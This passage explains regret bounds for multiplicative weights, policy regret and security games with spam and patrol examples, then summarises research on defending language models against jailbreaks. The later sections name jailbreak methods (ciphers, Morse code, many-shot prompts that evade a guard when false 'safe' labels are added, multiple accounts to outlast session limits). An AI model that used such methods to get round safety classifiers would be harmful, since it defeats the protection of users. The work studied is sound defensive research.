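Suppose η is about 0.69, so that each error halves a filter's weight. If the spammer sends only type 1 messages, which filter B misses, the probability of using B falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and the provider expects to miss fewer than 1.3 messages in total, however many are sent. If the spammer instead alternates between the types, starting with type 1, the probability of a miss alternates between 1/2 and 2/3. The provider misses 58 percent of the messages on average, while either filter alone would miss 50 percent. A smaller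 η lowers this miss rate but makes the provider slower to find the better filter.

Write L for the provider's expected total loss and L* for that of the best single filter in hindsight. A short argument bounds the regret, L − L*. The sum of the weights starts at N. In a round where the provider's expected loss is ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. After T rounds it is still at least as large as the best filter's own weight, which is e^(−ηL*), so

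$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le N\,e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term is the cost of finding the best filter and the second the cost of overreacting. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T). As *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states, the bound is then

$$L-L^*\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

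With 100 filters and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06, and the provider makes at most about 152 more errors than the best filter, or 1.5 percent of rounds. With a million filters, the bound rises only to 263. No algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln N), according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018). A provider that doesn't know T in advance can lower η over time, which raises the bound for 100 filters from 152 to about 215.

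The third step requires the provider to know how every filter would have performed. For spam, the provider can run stored messages through all the filters, but someone still has to label the messages correctly.

### Reaching the value of the game

A provider that knows the whole loss table can compute its equilibrium mixture and play it from the start. Freund and Schapire point out that the table may be unknown or too large for this computation, and that the opponent may not be truly adversarial. They prove that the average loss per round of their multiplicative-weights method exceeds the value of the game by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. This holds because the method does nearly as well as the best single filter in hindsight, which does at least as well as any fixed mixture. The equilibrium mixture is one such mixture, and it loses no more than the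 value on average against any sequence of attacks.

The value of the two-filter game is 1/2. Even if the spammer sees the weights before each of 10,000 messages and always sends the type more likely to get through, the provider misses at most 50.6 percent of them, as long as it hides each draw until the message is sent. If the spammer sends only type 1, the provider misses at most 59 messages, while a provider that kept flipping a fair coin would miss about 5,000.

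Freund and Schapire also use the method to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose the attacker gives the best reply to the provider's mixture in every round, and the average loss is A. No attack can cause a loss above A against the average of the provider's mixtures, because the attacker's reply in each round was already the most damaging one. Every filter loses at least A minus the regret per round against the average of the attacks. The gap between committing first and committing second is therefore at most the regret per round, which can be made arbitrarily small. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (1999), also by Freund and Schapire, returns to the method and again proves bounds that hold for any opponent. FRAT, the mixture training of Xie and colleagues, uses the same update to adjust the networks' probabilities.

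### Attackers who would have acted otherwise

Regret compares the provider's loss with the loss another filter would have had against the same attacks, but attackers might have sent different ones if that filter had been running.

Suppose a provider can either block spam or block it and also report the senders to their network. Reporting costs the provider 0.1 a day in staff time. It has no effect on that day's spam but keeps most of the senders away the next day.

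| Provider's loss for the day | Did not report yesterday | Reported yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Only blocks today | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blocks and reports today | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each day, a provider loses 0.1 less by only blocking than by reporting, so a provider that uses multiplicative weights learns never to report. Over 1,000 days, a provider that only blocks loses 500. Its regret is zero because, given the spam that arrived, it would have lost more each day by reporting. But a provider that reported every day would have lost about 200.

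Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes the reaction into account. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on all of the player's choices so far. If the player chose x₁ to x_T, the two kinds of regret are

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \max_y\ \sum_{t=1}^T\Big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\Big]$$

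$$\text{policy:}\quad \max_y\ \sum_{t=1}^T\Big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-f_t(y,\dots,y)\Big]$$

We calculate ordinary regret by changing one choice at a time and keeping the history fixed. For policy regret we replace the whole history, so the attacker reacts to y from the start. In the example, the policy regret is about 300. Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret by "cheating", or settling on a choice that makes the attacker punish every alternative equally.

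No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every attacker. The proof uses an attacker that looks only at the player's first choice. If that choice was a particular option y, the loss is 1 in every later round whatever the player does, and otherwise it is 0. A player who picks y first with probability p has an expected policy regret of about pT over T rounds, but zero ordinary regret. A provider that lets attackers download its filter on the first day may be in a similar position, because it can't take the copies back.

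The situation is better when attackers react only to the last m rounds. The player can then keep each choice for a block of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and learn only from the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the attacker behaves as if the player had always made this choice. If R(J) bounds the ordinary regret of the learning algorithm over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

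$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which counts the rounds still affected by the previous choice, but leave fewer blocks to learn from. The player sees only the loss of the choice it made, which makes this a harder problem, known as the bandit problem. A standard algorithm for it, EXP3, has a regret of at most √(7JN ln N) for N choices. With two choices, attackers who remember one round, 10,000 rounds and blocks of 16, the policy regret is at most about 1,890, or 19 percent of the rounds. Over a million rounds, with blocks of 74, the bound falls to 4 percent. At best, the policy regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, so a provider needs much more time to learn when attackers react.

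### Learning whom to commit against

Police patrols and airport guards face this problem regularly. In Conitzer's security games, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target before the attacker picks a target. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service use algorithms to compute these probabilities, but the algorithms need an estimate of what attackers want.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, replace the estimate with a list of k possible attacker types. In each round, the defender commits to guarding probabilities q_t, and an attacker a_t, whose type may be any on the list, attacks the target b(a_t, q_t) that it likes best given those probabilities. If U is the defender's payoff, the regret is

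$$\max_q\ \sum_{t=1}^T U\big(b(a_t,q),\,q\big)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^T U\big(b(a_t,q_t),\,q_t\big)$$

The alternative commitment q faces the attacks that attackers would have chosen in response to it. The defender can calculate these attacks because it knows what each attacker type wants. In the spam example, the learner had no information about how senders would react to reporting.

The defender can choose from infinitely many commitments, and the payoff jumps when a tiny change in the guarding probabilities sends an attacker to a different target. Balcan, Blum and colleagues divide the commitments into regions within which no attacker type changes its target. The payoff is linear inside each region, so the defender only has to consider the regions' corners, of which there are finitely many. Multiplicative weights or a similar method can then choose among these corners.

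If the defender learns the attacker's type after each round, the regret over T rounds with n targets and k types is on the order of √(T n²k log nk). If it learns only which target the attacker chose, the regret grows like T^(2/3). With 10 targets, 3 types and payoffs from −1 to 1, the first bound is about 0.32 per round after 10,000 rounds, leaving out the constant. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a later algorithm with an average regret of at most 2√(k/T), or 0.035 in the same example, on payoffs from 0 to 1. It assumes that the defender can compute the best commitment against a known mix of types, which is NP-hard in general.

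The list of types is essential. Balcan, Blum and colleagues construct a game with three targets in which the defender loses 1 unless the attacker goes to the middle one. The defender chooses only the probability of guarding the first target instead of the third. The first attacker goes to the middle target only if this probability lies in a particular half of the range from 0 to 1, the second only if it lies in a particular half of that half, and so on. If a coin picks the half each time, the defender guesses wrong in half of the rounds on average. Some fixed probability lies in all of the chosen intervals, and the defender would have lost nothing by using it throughout, so the regret is T/2. For T rounds, the game needs fewer than 2^(T+1) types.

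Every attacker in this model does what is best for it on the day, but an attacker who expects to return may accept a worse result now to mislead the learning algorithm and gain later. A thief who prefers the jewellery shop could rob the bakery for a few months, until the police move their patrols there. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies such attackers. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) criticises earlier algorithms for assuming that the attacker responds truthfully. In a zero-sum game, patience gains the attacker little, because Freund and Schapire's guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks. The danger arises when the defender's best commitment depends on aims that the attacker can fake.

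### One example of each jailbreak

Language-model developers can't list every type of attacker in advance. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a developer can learn from a single example of a new jailbreak. Their system has a guard, a separate classifier that reads each prompt before the model answers it. They built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies, including gradual persuasion over several messages and requests written in a cipher.

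For each strategy, the defender sees one or more successful attacks. Another language model then writes up to 1,000 variations that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. They tried five ways of using the results, and the best was to train the guard on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. The other four were writing text-matching rules, training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, showing the guard the most similar known attacks, and adding a reminder to each prompt.

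Peng and colleagues tested the defenses on new requests that used the same strategies and on altered versions of the strategies. In one case, the defender saw ciphers that shift letters or replace them with number codes, while the altered attack used Morse code. Given one example per strategy, the retrained guard cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6 percent and of altered ones by 93.6 percent, averaged over three models. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. Part of the guard's gain came from the generated variations. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12 percent without them and about 1.3 percent with 1,000 per strategy.

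All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. The increase was smallest for the retrained guard because Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They call the increase minimal. But the harmless prompts in training and in the test both came from the WildChat collection. They concede that part of this result may come from the guard adapting to that collection, so another service's users might see more refusals.

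In the earlier example, attackers got 560 harmful replies in the week before the patch. If a patch cut the success rate of the next variant by 93.6 percent, from 40 to 2.6 percent, 200 attempts a day would yield about 5 harmful replies, and the variant would need about 110 days to match the original's 560. However, the altered attacks in the benchmark were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to find one that the retrained guard would miss. Peng and colleagues leave open whether attackers who know the method could exploit it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past four other text filters most of the time. One possible route is to add false safety labels to the prompt. Peng and colleagues' many-shot jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests, failed against the original guard until they added a note to each example claiming that the message was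 safe.

The method also assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful reply after sending it. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties, such as the one Anthropic expanded in 2024, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Bounties shorten the time to detection if most people who find jailbreaks report them and search in the same ways as malicious users. If nine out of ten finders would report a jailbreak, and all are equally quick, there is a 90 percent chance that the developer hears of it before any malicious user finds it. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful reply can cause substantial damage.

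### Ending the session

A patch for everyone takes days, but a provider can react to one user within seconds. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied this with a public game run by their company, Lakera. Players try to make a language model reveal a password, through a series of levels with different defenses. More than a million people have played since May 2023. For the study, the researchers randomly assigned models and tasks and randomized the order of some levels. In five weeks of late 2024 they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

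The three main defenses were a search for telltale words, a second model that judged each exchange, and a long instruction to the model not to reveal the password. When the researchers sent each session's last prompt through all three, only 14.5 percent triggered every defense. One level blocked a prompt if any of the three flagged it. The players who reached that level had all beaten each defense separately, and between 2.9 and 6.4 percent of them got through, depending on the model's task.

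Pfister and colleagues then looked at the attacks that none of the three had caught. Many came from players whose earlier prompts had raised alarms. Shutting down a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75 percent of these attacks.

This limits the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues found so useful against randomized classifiers. Suppose each attack gets through with probability 0.1 and otherwise raises an alarm, and an honest user sends 20 prompts. The table gives the results for different limits on the number of alarms.

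| Alarms before the session ends | Attacker succeeds | Attacker with ten accounts succeeds | Honest user shut out (2% of prompts raise an alarm) | Honest user shut out (10% of prompts raise an alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 33% | 88% |
| 2 | 19% | 88% | 6% | 61% |
| 3 | 27% | 96% | 0.7% | 32% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% | under 0.01% | 4% |

Pfister and colleagues choose the limit by maximising

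$$V=(1-\lambda)\,Q+\lambda\,R$$

where Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, R is the share of honest sessions that run to the end, and λ is the weight the developer gives to honest users. With λ = 1/2, the best limit in this example is two alarms for users who rarely raise one and five for users who often do, such as security researchers asking about attacks. The estimate of R therefore depends heavily on whose prompts the developer uses to measure it. Pfister and colleagues found large differences for most defenses between 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 that they had written to resemble attacks. Their honest sessions were also artificial, since they strung together prompts drawn at random to match the length of the attackers' sessions.

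The third column shows how much the defense depends on how hard it is to open a new account. An attacker who can open accounts freely gets three more tries with each one, so a provider that limits alarms also has to make accounts hard to open or find ways to link them.

The 75 percent figure comes from applying the limit afterwards to recorded games. The game's levels blocked single prompts and never ended a session, so players lost nothing by raising alarms. Players who knew that a third alarm would end the game could have practised on another chat assistant first and saved their three tries for the prompts that worked there.
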